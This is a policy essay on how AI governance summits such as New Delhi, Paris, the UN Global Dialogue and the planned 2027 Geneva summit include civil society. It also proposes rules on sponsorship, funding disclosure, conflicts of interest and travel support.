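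The equal division suits a general summit. A host seeking only to agree rules for testing dangerous models could fairly spend more time on loss of control and misuse, and one planning a declaration on work could leave those two subjects out. Either host should disclose this choice when it announces the theme, and name a forum where people with similar power will discuss the omitted subjects.

After the summit, someone should reclassify the sessions using the chairs' notes. If participants spent the two hours scheduled for outside testing entirely on biological weapons, those hours belong under long-term risks, even if the programme listed them differently.

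## Giving participants influence as well as attendance

Even a balanced programme can leave some participants with no influence on the outcome. A rights group may get an hour-long session on surveillance that no minister attends, while a company spends the same hour with officials finishing the declaration. An auditor can distinguish four kinds of participation and look for evidence of each.

| Kind of participation | What the participant can do | Observable sign |
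|---|---|---|
| Being present | Enter the room and listen | The participant is on the admission list for the session, and not only for the venue |
| Speaking | Put an argument to people who decide | A transcript contains the speech, and a minister or negotiator was in the room |
| Setting the agenda | Choose what the meeting discusses | The final programme has a topic or speaker that the participant proposed and that an earlier version lacked |
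| Drafting the outcome | Change the text | The participant had a draft in time to comment, and the next version contains the change or the host gave a reason for refusing it |

These do not always come in order. A company's lawyer who never enters the venue may email a sentence that ends up in a declaration, and a campaigner may give the opening speech without seeing a draft. Agenda-setting is usually easier to check than drafting because hosts publish their programmes. An auditor can see what changed by saving a copy each time the host updates the programme.

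### New Delhi's open venue and closed day

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 let in far more people than any earlier one because anyone could register. Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (2026) reports an estimated 50,000 people at the main venue, many of them looking for jobs or funding for non-profit projects. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation told the reporter that she kept meeting young people who were using AI to start businesses and social projects.

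However, the crowds caused security queues and traffic that made some speakers miss their own panels. Many delegates said some of the best conversations were happening at private dinners in nearby hotels. Those dinners were closed to the students who could walk into the venue. Priya Vora, who runs the Digital Impact Alliance, thought the week had reinforced some of the divisions between groups.

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society could not attend on the day of the Indian prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were there. The article comes from a research centre at the National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors. The two organised their own meeting of more than 400 experts during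 the summit, so they have an interest in hosts taking such meetings seriously, but they also saw the arrangements at first hand.

Alanoca and Okolo, drawing on remarks by Alondra Nelson, describe a narrower exclusion, in which civil society organisations were shut out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the technology chief executives attended. In both accounts, campaigners missed the sessions with the most powerful guests. Security may have been one reason, with so many leaders in one building, but the organisers still admitted executives.

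The AI Now Institute observes that summit hosts before India also consistently set aside the second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few civil society participants.

The Indian government also gave outsiders other ways to take part. It set up expert engagement groups and working groups, and the results of the working groups are on its IndiaAI website. It accredited pre-summit events hosted by many kinds of organisation, and it included civil society sessions both on the main programme and around it. This description comes from Hickok and colleagues, who criticise the summit and so have no reason to flatter it. It is good evidence that civil society could speak, and some evidence that it had a role in the preparations.

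By Apar Gupta's count, government bodies organised about 40% of the 793 public events, and companies and industry associations organised about 35%. These figures give only a rough idea of who controlled the programme. Gupta published them the day before the summit opened, so they describe what was planned rather than what took place. He seems to count some technical and academic institutions as government bodies, and he doesn't say how he classified events that a ministry and a company organised together. He also counts each event once, regardless of audience size. He calls his keyword count rough but doesn't say the same of these figures. Gupta founded a digital rights group that often criticises the Indian government.

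Other organisations ran nearly 200 events, about a quarter of the total, or more if the two groups overlap. Universities, charities and campaigners must therefore have had many chances to choose a subject and invite speakers, far more than at Bletchley. But none of their sessions had the standing of the leaders' plenary.

There is much less evidence that civil society affected the text. Hickok and colleagues found no defined route from its sessions to the declaration, and write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". They call this a "participation paradox", in which campaigners are invited to speak more often but still have little part in setting the agenda or making decisions.

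They also complain that the declaration falls short on human rights and provides no way to track its promises. This is weaker evidence of exclusion, because governments might have refused such wording even with campaigners in the room. Michael Kratsios, an American technology adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. A better test would be to look for each of the working groups' published recommendations in successive drafts of the declaration. If a recommendation appeared in an early draft but not in a later one, that would show that the drafters had at least read it.

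### The steering committee in Paris

France had done almost the reverse a year earlier. Its summit had a multistakeholder steering committee and working groups, but restricted access to the main event. In principle, a place on a steering committee gives participants more influence than attendance alone, because the committee meets while the programme can still change. Hickok and colleagues call the impact of the Paris groups "variable", but give no example of a decision that any of them changed. The committee's minutes would be the obvious place to look for one.

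According to the AI Now Institute, many campaigners in Paris used the theme of public-interest AI to argue that an open, public-interest alternative would fail unless governments also tackled the market power of the technology giants. But the news coverage that lasted was about President Macron promoting France's own AI companies. Civil society groups can help choose a summit's theme and still have little control over what the host does with it.

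### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, separate from the summit series (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The first was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to every member state and to accredited organisations, but not to people attending purely in a personal capacity (eTrade for all, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

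Campaigners tried early to influence the format of the UN's AI dialogue. In Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a letter of 16 April, 32 organisations asked the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, for at least half of the time to go to participants from outside government. They also asked for a civil society liaison to support the co-chairs, background documents seven working days in advance, and published reports explaining what had happened to people's contributions. The letter cites UN precedents for many of these requests and says they "are not novel demands".

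The co-chairs gave them part of what they wanted by appointing two co-leads for each of the four themes, a minister and someone from outside government. The co-chairs' June letter (United Nations, 2026) lists the four non-government co-leads: a co-founder of the technology company Yellow.ai, and the heads of DiploFoundation, the Partnership on AI and Lawyers Hub Africa. The co-leads were to open the sessions, help settle the programmes and help record the main points.

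This is better evidence of shared agenda-setting than anything from New Delhi or Paris, but it has two limits. The co-chairs had circulated a draft of the themes on 1 April, six weeks before they invited anyone to apply. They also chose all eight co-leads from 366 expressions of interest, so no group outside government picked its own representative.

The co-chairs consulted widely too. Aneja and Gupta report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other kind of participant. The co-chairs also asked how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing meetings. It remains unclear how far the suggestions affected the result.

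Attendance figures for the Dialogue are almost as inconsistent as those for New Delhi, and registrations, the easiest figure to collect, are the least informative. At the closing ceremony, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, spoke of more than 4,200 registered participants, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The next day he put participation at 2,200, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). The co-chairs' summary reports more than 3,000 participants, from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

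The Association for Progressive Communications, a network that had signed the April letter, gave a keynote in the high-level segment for governments, according to its *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026). But at a meeting on 8 July, several other organisations said they had had no chance to engage, and participants described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

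Five civil society coalitions made a similar complaint in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs but said the meeting gave governments and others few opportunities to engage directly, and that too few women and Indigenous people were heard. They also asked the organisers to confirm speakers explicitly and to make any panel changes at least two weeks beforehand, which suggests that some people had prepared for a slot they did not get. The Salvadoran co-chair, Egriselda López, had already acknowledged that Indigenous, environmental and women's groups were missing, and partly blamed language barriers.

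The Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs rather than a negotiated declaration, and Tammsaar promised that it would reflect disagreement as well as agreement. The five coalitions wanted the summary to call for bans or moratoriums on some uses of AI, including mass biometric surveillance. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of agreement, none of which mentions bans. The closest is that human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.

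That omission does not show that the co-chairs ignored the coalitions, because they could hardly have reported agreement on a ban that many governments would have opposed. A sentence explaining what happened to the request would have shown whether the co-chairs considered it.

The Dialogue could be more open than the summits partly because less depended on it. Aneja and Gupta point out that the UN has no power to turn these discussions into enforceable commitments, and that the United States either stayed out of the Dialogue or played only a marginal part. If the Dialogue ever began to negotiate obligations, many governments would probably want to meet in private.

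### The keynote at AI for Good

Speakers have less influence when organisers can edit their speeches. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) runs AI for Good, a yearly UN summit in Geneva. The organisers invited Abeba Birhane to give a keynote at the July 2025 summit on the claim that AI serves social good. Birhane is a cognitive scientist in Dublin who later co-wrote the study of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture.

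She had sent a summary more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead, according to Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*. Two hours before the talk, the organisers told her that she had to change it. She could turn it into an informal interview without slides or go through them and remove what the organisers objected to. Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, an interview published two days after the talk, gives her account of what followed:

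- She removed the references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel.
- She changed "genocide" to "war crimes".
- She removed a slide that linked Meta to illegal downloading of data.
- She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco.

The organisers said she could speak only if she dropped that image or added hundreds of other logos, so that it did not single out those companies. Another speaker then mentioned The New York Times. About ten minutes later the organisers relented, and she spoke with the slide in place.

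The ITU replied that every speaker was free to give a personal view of technology's place in society. It did not deny demanding cuts, according to the news site Coda Story. A UN agency answers to governments on every side of a war, so it has a reason to be cautious about accusations on its main stage, and the suggestion about extra logos is consistent with that caution. But the organisers had the slides for a week and raised the problem only on the morning of the talk, which left the speaker no time to argue, appeal or withdraw quietly.

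Birhane concluded that the ITU wanted to protect business. Of the 82 main-stage speakers she counted, 37 came from industry, five from universities and three from civil society, which supports part of the complaint. But there is no published evidence that a company or sponsor asked for the cuts. The organisers may have acted on their own guess about what sponsors or governments would dislike.

A host can easily avoid such disputes by sending its content rules with the invitation and giving up the right to object after a fixed date. Speakers should ask for those rules before they accept.

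### Shared sessions and chosen delegates

Hickok and colleagues propose "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate together instead of holding parallel meetings. The UN Dialogue tried something like this on its last afternoon. The programme set aside 90 minutes for government statements, followed by a 90-minute plenary for everyone.

The plenary had a mix of speakers but little exchange between them. The head of Current AI, the partnership launched in Paris, described a plan to build a public chatbot from open components made in several countries. Russia's deputy digital minister spoke next, praised Russia's language models and complained that a few suppliers restrict access to the technology. A moderator could have asked whether Russia would open its models to such a project, but the chair thanked each speaker and called the next. In January, the NYU Center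 on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had warned against two days of scripted national statements, and mixing the speakers does not solve that problem if everyone still reads from a script.

Giving half the time to people from outside government, as the 32 organisations asked, would not have solved the problem either. Half of a 90-minute session is enough for 15 three-minute speeches. With more than 1,000 organisations taking part, fewer than one in 60 would have spoken.

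Shared sessions work better in small groups with one question to answer. In an hour, twelve people get five minutes each, which is long enough to reply to someone. Ministers may be less frank in front of campaigners, so a host can reasonably keep a private session for bargaining. The shared session should come first, while the text can still change.

Who chooses the twelve matters more in a small meeting. If the host picks them, it can favour critics who are easy to work with. Each constituency, such as trade unions or disability groups, could instead choose its own delegate. Civil society can organise itself well enough to do this, since the five coalitions published their joint account, with recommendations on all four themes, within four weeks of the Dialogue.

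Under self-selection, well-staffed organisations that work in English can dominate a coalition. All five of these coalitions would also still have had to find the Indigenous groups that the co-chairs missed. If one foundation is the main funder of most members, the delegate they elect may have the same funder as the people the host would have picked. A constituency should therefore publish its membership, how it voted and each delegate's main funder, and change its delegates regularly. The host could reserve some places for groups that no coalition includes.

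### Published responses to submissions

The easiest remedy is for the host to publish every submission along with what it did in response. Switzerland is well placed to try this before the Geneva summit. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes a consultation that collected 55 written contributions, 52 of them substantive, and held a roundtable. The organisers gave their report to a Swiss government platform in April 2026, 14 months before the summit, so the contributions could still influence the planning.

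The report groups the contributions by recurring theme and does not attribute comments from the roundtable to anyone. Officials can read this format quickly, but it favours points that many people made. If only a labellers' association mentions the pay of people who review violent images, a summary of common themes could leave the point out. Contributors also cannot tell from such a report what the government decided.

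A response log would fill both gaps. Each row would list a request, the host's answer and where any change appears in the programme or text. If an official spent half an hour on each of the 52 contributions, the log would take 26 hours. For a consultation with thousands of responses, officials could group identical requests and answer each group once.

The log would not require anyone to accept a proposal, and officials could fill it with phrases such as "noted with thanks". Hosts also have to protect other governments' confidences, but they could still write that "several delegations" had opposed a sentence, so its supporters would know to lobby governments rather than the host. An empty or evasive answer would be useful too, because a journalist could ask about it.

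### The São Paulo guidelines

Several groups want summit hosts to adopt the São Paulo guidelines, which came out of NETmundial+10, a 2024 internet governance meeting led by Brazil. The guidelines set out how governments, companies, engineers and civil society can make decisions together. The April letter to the UN co-chairs recommends them for sharing information, coordinating work and deliberating about outcomes. A speaker on the Dialogue's last day wanted them to guide every new AI governance process, arguing that developers build AI largely from internet data and deliver it over the internet.

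That argument is only partly convincing. Internet governance practices developed over more than 20 years, and much of the work involves technical coordination that engineers and companies carry out themselves. A summit declaration needs the agreement of governments, and no guideline can make a reluctant government accept a text because the other participants support it. The guidelines are more useful earlier, when the host is choosing subjects and collecting views.

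Switzerland already seems sympathetic. Rémy Friedmann, a Swiss foreign ministry adviser, told the meeting on 8 July that preparations for 2027 would connect existing communities instead of creating new ones and involve people from the start. He described the Swiss approach to human rights as consistent with the guidelines. Almost any host could say the same, so the promise needs dates. Switzerland could announce when it will publish the draft agenda, when comments close and who will see the draft declaration. Observers could then check whether the documents appeared on time without having to agree on what "multistakeholder" means.

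### Randomly chosen citizens

All these remedies favour people who belong to an organisation. Organisers of a citizens' panel instead recruit members of the public by lottery, give them time with experts and ask for their conclusions.

The People's Panel on AI, which met alongside the 2023 Bletchley summit, had 11 members, according to its organisers' account in the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*. The Sortition Foundation chose them by a lottery that reflected the country's mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups and familiarity with AI. It also took account of region, deprivation and whether people lived in towns or the countryside.

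Over four days the members went to sessions of the AI Fringe, a set of public events around the summit. They questioned experts, tried AI tools and discussed what they had learned each day. Their tasks were to summarise these lessons, compare them with their hopes and expectations, imagine how the public might take part in future decisions, and make recommendations.

The panel showed that people with no special knowledge could take on these tasks in under a week, but it had no formal part in the summit. Its members watched the proceedings on a livestream rather than attending, so they could not question ministers. Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, before the panel could finish its recommendations.

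Eleven people are also too few to represent a country. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a simple random sample of 11 people has about a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of including at least one member of it, compared with over 99% for a sample of 100. Adjusting the lottery for age or region, as the Sortition Foundation did, guarantees some variety but cannot cover every combination of traits. All the members lived in Britain, so the panel could not speak for people elsewhere, such as a labeller in Kenya.

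A small panel can still raise questions that experts have stopped asking. It is also harder to fill with a funder's allies than a list of organisations, because its members are chosen by lottery. Connected by Data's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* claims that public participation makes decisions more resistant to capture. This is plausible for the choice of members, but whoever runs the panel still picks the question, the experts and the reading material. A company that paid for all three could have considerable influence over 11 people who had never studied the subject. Panels should therefore have several funders and let members call their own witnesses.

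The Citizens' Track is a project that aims to link public discussions with AI governance on a large scale. Its supporters want hundreds of community assemblies around the world, each following local customs. They also want "docking points", formal channels for bringing the assemblies' views into the UN Dialogue and the Geneva summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Participants at a July workshop on the plan recommended funding the assemblies locally and from varied sources to keep them independent.

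The docking points, where an assembly's conclusions enter the official meetings, matter most and do not exist yet. One could be a half-hour at the start of a ministerial session in which two assembly members present a recommendation and a minister has to answer. The timing in 2027 is convenient because the second UN Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. Assemblies that finished by April could present their conclusions at both.

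### Whether to attend at all

About a month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute asked whether groups that challenge technology companies should "even engage", and gave reasons for and against.

The first argument for staying away is that a week at a summit takes time from more effective campaigns. The institute thinks that fights over AI are most effective within countries, and often within a single town that is deciding on a data centre. The summits are also opaque, and individual governments and companies influence their agendas. They produce voluntary promises that can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before, and a well-known critic on the stage may make that illusion more convincing.

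The argument for attending a summit is that it gets people talking about how to govern AI, and campaigners can change the terms of that discussion. The British summit's focus on future catastrophes provoked a heated debate about present harms, and the French summit's theme encouraged people to describe alternatives to company-controlled AI. Before the New Delhi summit, the institute hoped to use the host's language of "democratization" to ask who owns the computing power and data.

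The British example is a weaker argument for attending than it first appears, because most of the named signatories of the open letter before Bletchley got wide coverage without an invitation. A group that mainly wants to change the public argument can do so without attending. For the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute and two partner organisations planned a series of conversations that did not depend on a good slot in the official programme. Attending does, however, allow direct contact that a letter cannot, and the institute's executive director had used a rare seat at Bletchley to address leaders and company executives in person.

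Birhane's choices suggest a sensible middle course. For years she turned down AI for Good's invitations to informal panels as not worth her time, and she accepted only when the organisers offered a keynote. When they demanded cuts, she decided that delivering part of her message was better than none. She later published the original and censored slides, and gave the full talk at MozFest, Mozilla's festival, according to the podcast Computer Says Maybe. The dispute probably brought her argument to people who would never have watched the keynote, though she does not expect another invitation.

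An organisation with few staff could put its conditions to the host in writing before it accepts an invitation. It needs to know which rooms its delegate can enter, who else will be there, whether the delegate will see a draft in time to comment, and whether anyone can edit what the delegate says. If the delegate will meet no decision-makers and see no draft, staff time is probably better spent at home. A coalition can send one delegate with a mandate from the rest while its other members campaign in their own countries.

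Refusing to attend a summit puts pressure on the host only if the host wants the guest there. New Delhi had tens of thousands of visitors, so the absence of one rights group would have gone unnoticed. Switzerland is easier to pressure because one of its ministers, Albert Rösti, has publicly called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). If several large coalitions said in early 2027 that they would not attend without access to the draft declaration, Swiss officials would have to grant it or explain why not.

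## Setting rules on sponsorship, disclosure and travel support

Switzerland had to look for money for the Geneva summit before it had a theme or a guest list. In May 2025, officials warned in a draft paper that the summit could not go ahead in Geneva unless somebody filled a gap of about 2 million Swiss francs. The draft appears in *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of papers from the communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA) that officials released under the freedom of information law. A host in this position needs rules for sponsors first, because its promises to them limit what it can offer everyone else.

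### What a sponsor receives

By December 2025 the ministries thought they could close the gap. The communications ministry was contributing 2 million francs, and the foreign ministry about 1.4 million in staff time and other support. Cantons, companies, foundations, civil society bodies and universities had promised another 2.5 million, 1.75 million of it in writing. The ministries did not name these partners. In the May draft they had recorded interest from IBM and Swisscom, a Swiss telecoms company, but at that point they had not discussed sums with any company.

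The estimated cost has risen since then. The December draft put it at 4.9 million francs, or 5.4 million with a reserve. In August 2026 the Swiss government, the Federal Council, put the main event at around 6 million. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes nearly 6 million in planned federal spending. The official announcement gives the figure only as the cost, so sponsors may be paying part of it. If all the promised outside money arrives, it will cover about 42% of the event's cost. The private share would be smaller, since cantons and many universities are public.

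Even at 6 million francs, the Geneva summit would cost less than the British or French one. The ministries estimated that Britain spent about 43 million francs and France about 11 million. They planned to save money by inviting ministers instead of heads of government, who need more security, and by holding the summit next to AI for Good.

The papers also list what sponsors would get for their money:

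| Package | Price from (francs) | Places at the core summit | Part in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 250,000 | 6 | A seat on an official panel, and a side event |
| Silver | 75,000 | 4 | A side event |
| Bronze | 25,000 | 2 | None |
| Light | 5,000 | 1 | None |

Gold sponsors would also get two seats at a dinner for senior executives. In practice, a sponsor would get into the core summit by paying 5,000 francs, even though the summit is by invitation only and sells no tickets.

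Ten gold sponsors would bring in the whole 2.5 million francs. Together they would receive 60 places, less than 3% of the roughly 2,200 people the draft budgets lunch for. Their ten panel seats matter more, because a gold sponsor would have a contractual right to speak, while a small charity would have to persuade the organisers that it had something useful to say.

The government promised in August that sponsors' money "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". The sponsorship packages predate this promise, and officials may have changed them since. If gold sponsors still get a seat on an official panel, their money probably does influence the official agenda. Publishing the current packages would show whether they still get one.

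A host could refuse all sponsors. This would remove the suspicion, but taxpayers would have to replace the money, and governments with less money than Switzerland's might never host. Refusing only companies whose products the summit discusses would cost less, but at an AI summit this would exclude much of the technology industry. The Swiss ministries require funders to have a sufficient connection to Switzerland. This rule does little about conflicts of interest, because IBM and Google both have research sites in or near Zurich.

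It would be better to limit what sponsors receive. They could have a logo, a stand and an invitation to the reception, but no speaking slot or automatic entry to the core summit. Their staff could still attend if they met the same criteria as everyone else. Some sponsors would pay less on these terms or drop out, so the host should start early and approach more of them. Capping each sponsor's contribution at, say, 10% of the total cost would also prevent the loss of one sponsor from endangering the event.

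The host should apply the same terms to foundations, since a donor worried about loss of control of AI has as much reason to want a panel seat as a chipmaker does. It should also publish each sponsor's name and contribution. The association digitalswitzerland, which promotes Switzerland's digital economy, calls itself an "official partner" of the summit. Sponsors who buy any of the four packages may use that phrase, so an outsider cannot tell whether the association paid, or how much.

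Sponsors may also take part in consultations about the agenda. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation, 2026) reports that a Swisscom employee attended the invitation-only roundtable in April 2026 that helped officials plan the summit, and that an IBM researcher answered the online call for ideas. The report doesn't list either company as a sponsor, and both had as much right to contribute as anyone else. But if either becomes a sponsor, the host should label its contributions as a sponsor's in the published record.

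### What participants disclose

Participants' own funding needs a separate rule. The host could put four questions on the registration form:

1. Who was your organisation's main funder last year, and roughly what share of its income did they provide?
2. Did you receive money, computing time or free access to models from any company or government taking part?
3. Does your main funder have a financial stake in a company whose products the summit will discuss?
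4. Who is paying for your trip?

A testing institute might disclose that one foundation provided 60% of its income, that the foundation's donor holds shares in a developer, that this developer gave the institute computing time worth 40,000 francs, and that the institute paid for its own flights. A minister who read this before a session could ask better questions, and an auditor would not have to search grant databases for weeks.

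Since COP28, in Dubai in 2023, the organisers of UN climate conferences have asked participants at registration where they work and how they are connected to the body that nominated them, and have published the answers. For COP30, in Belém, Brazil, in 2025, they also asked people outside government delegations to disclose who was funding their participation.

Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition that wants fossil fuel companies kept away from the talks, has used the lists of participants to count the industry's lobbyists. It counted 636 at COP27, 2,456 at COP28, 1,773 at COP29 and about 1,600 at COP30. The jump at COP28 is partly due to much higher attendance and better information about who was there. The coalition also counts people from trade associations and from energy companies that sell renewable power, so the totals include some people who did not come to defend oil and gas.

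The fossil fuel industry kept attending after disclosure made its presence easier to see. The number of lobbyists is also a poor guide to what a conference decides. COP28 had by far the most lobbyists, and it was the first of these conferences to call on countries to move away from fossil fuels. COP30 had fewer, and its main decision did not mention fossil fuels. Lobbyists may have weakened both texts, but it is impossible to tell from how many attended.

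At the COP30 climate summit, the question about funding did not apply to lobbyists who attended as members of a government's delegation. An AI summit that questioned only charities and companies would similarly miss an AI developer's employee who came as a minister's adviser. Everyone, including members of official delegations, should therefore answer the same questions, and badges should show a person's employer as well as their country.

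A form with four questions takes a large organisation a few minutes, but a small one may not have its accounts ready. Ranges such as "under 10%" or "over half" would be easier to provide than exact shares. Disclosure can also be dangerous in countries with "foreign agent" laws, where a rights group that publishes the name of an overseas donor may face an investigation or closure. The group could give the host the name in confidence, and the public list could say "foreign foundation, name withheld for safety". The host should report how many participants used this exception, so that outsiders would notice if companies started using it too.

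In the Swiss consultation, roundtable participants asked for openness about who the organisers invite and how they choose them. Some respondents to the online call also thought that concentrated philanthropic and lobbying money from "specific ideological movements" was shaping AI policy debates. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation do not name the movements or say what evidence the respondents gave. The organisers could use a disclosure form to check such a claim against the guest list.

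### When a conflict of interest should stop someone drafting

When a conflict of interest is disclosed, other participants learn about it, but the person who has it keeps the same role. A stricter rule would let that person speak but not write the summit's text.

The best-known precedent is the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty. Article 5.3 requires member countries to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and to do so openly where possible. The guidelines also advise officials to refuse partnerships with tobacco companies and any offers from them to draft laws or policies.

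The guidelines also cover organisations that work to further the industry's interests. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised about $80 million a year to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The World Health Organization said it would not work with the foundation and that governments should not either. It judged the foundation by its main funder, although the foundation described itself as independent.

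The treaty has a mixed record. The 2023 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, compiled by campaigners, found some interference in all 90 countries it covered. Switzerland signed the treaty in 2004 but had not ratified it 20 years later. These results show that adopting a rule like Article 5.3 is much easier than enforcing it. The rule may still have reduced interference, since nobody knows how much there would have been without it.

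Campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries have called for separating public and private interests and for binding rules on contact between governments and companies. Birhane and colleagues want people who resist the AI industry's influence to learn from these campaigns.

The comparison with tobacco has limits. The guidelines are based on the view that the industry's interests and public health are irreconcilable, which is fair for a product that kills many of the people who use it as intended. AI systems cause harm too, but they also do work that governments want done in their hospitals and schools.

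A government that wants to know whether an unreleased AI model can assist a cyberattack needs access to the model, and often needs the developer's earlier test results. State testing institutes reduce this dependence but still need the developer's cooperation. Health ministries, by contrast, can measure deaths from smoking without a cigarette company's help. The oil industry is a closer comparison than tobacco, because governments want oil companies' data on leaks and their engineers' help in stopping them. Climate conferences let oil companies attend, which leads to an argument about lobbyists every year.

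For AI, controlling contact with companies makes more sense than banning it. A host could publish a log of meetings between its summit team and anyone with a financial interest. It could also bar people from helping to draft any clause that would impose a duty on, or send money to, their own organisation, its owner or its main funder. They could still speak about the clause, correct factual errors and comment in writing. Companies would still negotiate their own voluntary promises.

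The rule would also affect organisations that few people think of as lobbyists. ETH Zurich and its sister university in Lausanne, EPFL, have trained an open Swiss language model. The consultation report recommends such models as a flagship contribution to the summit. Seven of the 42 people at the roundtable came from the two universities, and ETH's president had offered to help find money for the event. None of this is improper, and ETH's researchers know the model better than anyone. They should explain it to ministers, but someone else should draft any clause asking governments to fund models like it.

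The rule's main drawback is that people with conflicts of interest are often the ones who notice when a sentence makes no technical sense. An engineer from a developer might point out that a proposed test cannot detect what it is supposed to detect. The host can still get their help by applying the rule one clause at a time and asking for technical corrections in writing. If the host publishes the corrections, other experts can check whether any of them also weaken the duty.

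Governments need an exception, since a state that owns an AI developer cannot withdraw from negotiating a declaration it will have to sign. It can disclose the ownership, and the chair can ask a different government to propose wording on that point. The rule should also cover the organisers, because Matt Clifford had business links to two of DeepMind's founders while he was preparing the Bletchley summit. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, coordinates the Geneva summit as the Swiss government's delegate. There is no sign that she has a conflict, so publishing a declaration of interests should be easy.

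### A limit on seats with the same main funder

One funder may still support many of the people in the room even if every participant discloses its funding and follows the drafting rule. A host could limit the share of seats that go to organisations with the same main funder. In the earlier example, one funder supported eight of the 20 civil society seats. A limit of a quarter would reduce this to five and free three seats for groups with other funders. If those three groups all had different funders, the equivalent number of equal funders would rise from 4.3 to 6.9.

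The limit has serious drawbacks, however. It could exclude a good expert because of other people's grants, most often in AI safety, where one donor was likely to provide more than half of the money in 2026. It would also be harder on poor organisations than on rich ones, since a new group in Nairobi may have only one funder while an old university has hundreds. Funders might get around the limit by passing grants through intermediaries so that the same money appeared under several names.

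These problems suggest a modest version of the rule. It should count only organisations that get more than half of their income from one original source, however many bodies the money passes through. It should apply to scarce opportunities, such as speaking to ministers or commenting on drafts, and not to general admission. For small groups, the limit could be two seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever is larger, since a quarter of four seats is only one.

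The host could exceed the limit if it published a reason, such as "the only three institutes that have tested this type of model share a funder". Organisations with the same funder could also agree on one delegate, as trade unions often do. The same limit should cover laboratories that depend on one company and institutes that depend on one government, because a host that applied it only to foundations would be singling out funders it disliked instead of reducing concentration.

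A host that limits how many seats one funder's grantees can take also needs money for travel support, because the limit will not bring in new groups if they cannot afford the trip.

### A travel fund that donors do not control

A donor that pays for a delegate's flight decides who can attend, even if it never mentions policy. In a pooled fund, several donors contribute and an independent administrator chooses the recipients. The UN climate secretariat runs such a fund for delegates from developing countries. The fund depends on voluntary contributions and has at times run short.

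An AI summit could copy this model with a few extra conditions. No donor should provide more than a quarter of the money or see the applications before the administrator has made its choices. The selection panel should publish its criteria, include people from the regions that the fund supports, and ignore applicants' opinions about AI. The fund should book flights and hotels itself, because someone who earns a few hundred francs a month cannot pay 2,500 in advance and wait for a refund.

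A pooled fund is slower than a direct grant, and some donors will give less if they cannot invite their own grantees or take credit for particular delegates. Hosts can make up for the lost donations by putting part of every sponsorship payment into the fund. For Geneva, where outside partners had promised 2.5 million francs, a 15% share would add 375,000 francs.

Swiss officials have made encouraging statements about participation. The minister Albert Rösti wants participation in AI by everyone, including developing countries, to be a main question at the summit, according to La Télé. In *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the federal communications office, BAKOM, promises preparatory events and consultations open to civil society. The ambassador Schneider says in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that Switzerland and its partners will try to help "less resourced communities" find their way around the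 many meetings on AI.

None of these statements includes a promise to pay for anyone's trip. The December draft budget had no travel fund, but it set aside 30,000 francs for the expenses of important outside participants, such as speakers, and another 30,000 for help with visas and invitation letters. The government's August announcement does not mention travel support. In the Swiss consultation, some respondents asked for fast-track visas and financial compensation for participants from lower-income countries.

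The next table shows the estimated cost of bringing 100 of them to Geneva. The hotel prices come from the draft budget, where the line for the Swiss team lists 25 people for four nights at 200 francs but gives a total of 40,000 francs instead of 20,000. Either the total is wrong or the real price is 400 francs a night, so the table shows both prices. The visa fee is the standard €90 for adults. The other prices are assumptions, and flights are the least certain.

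| Cost in francs | Hotel at 200 a night | Hotel at 400 a night |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight (assumed) | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Four nights in a hotel | 800 | 1,600 |
| Visa fee, rounded | 90 | 90 |
| Trip to the consulate (assumed) | 150 | 150 |
| Meals, insurance and local transport (assumed) | 300 | 300 |
| Total for one delegate | 2,540 | 3,340 |
| Total for 100 delegates | 254,000 | 334,000 |
| With 10% for administration and emergencies | 279,400 | 367,400 |
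| Share of a 6 million franc event | 4.7% | 6.1% |

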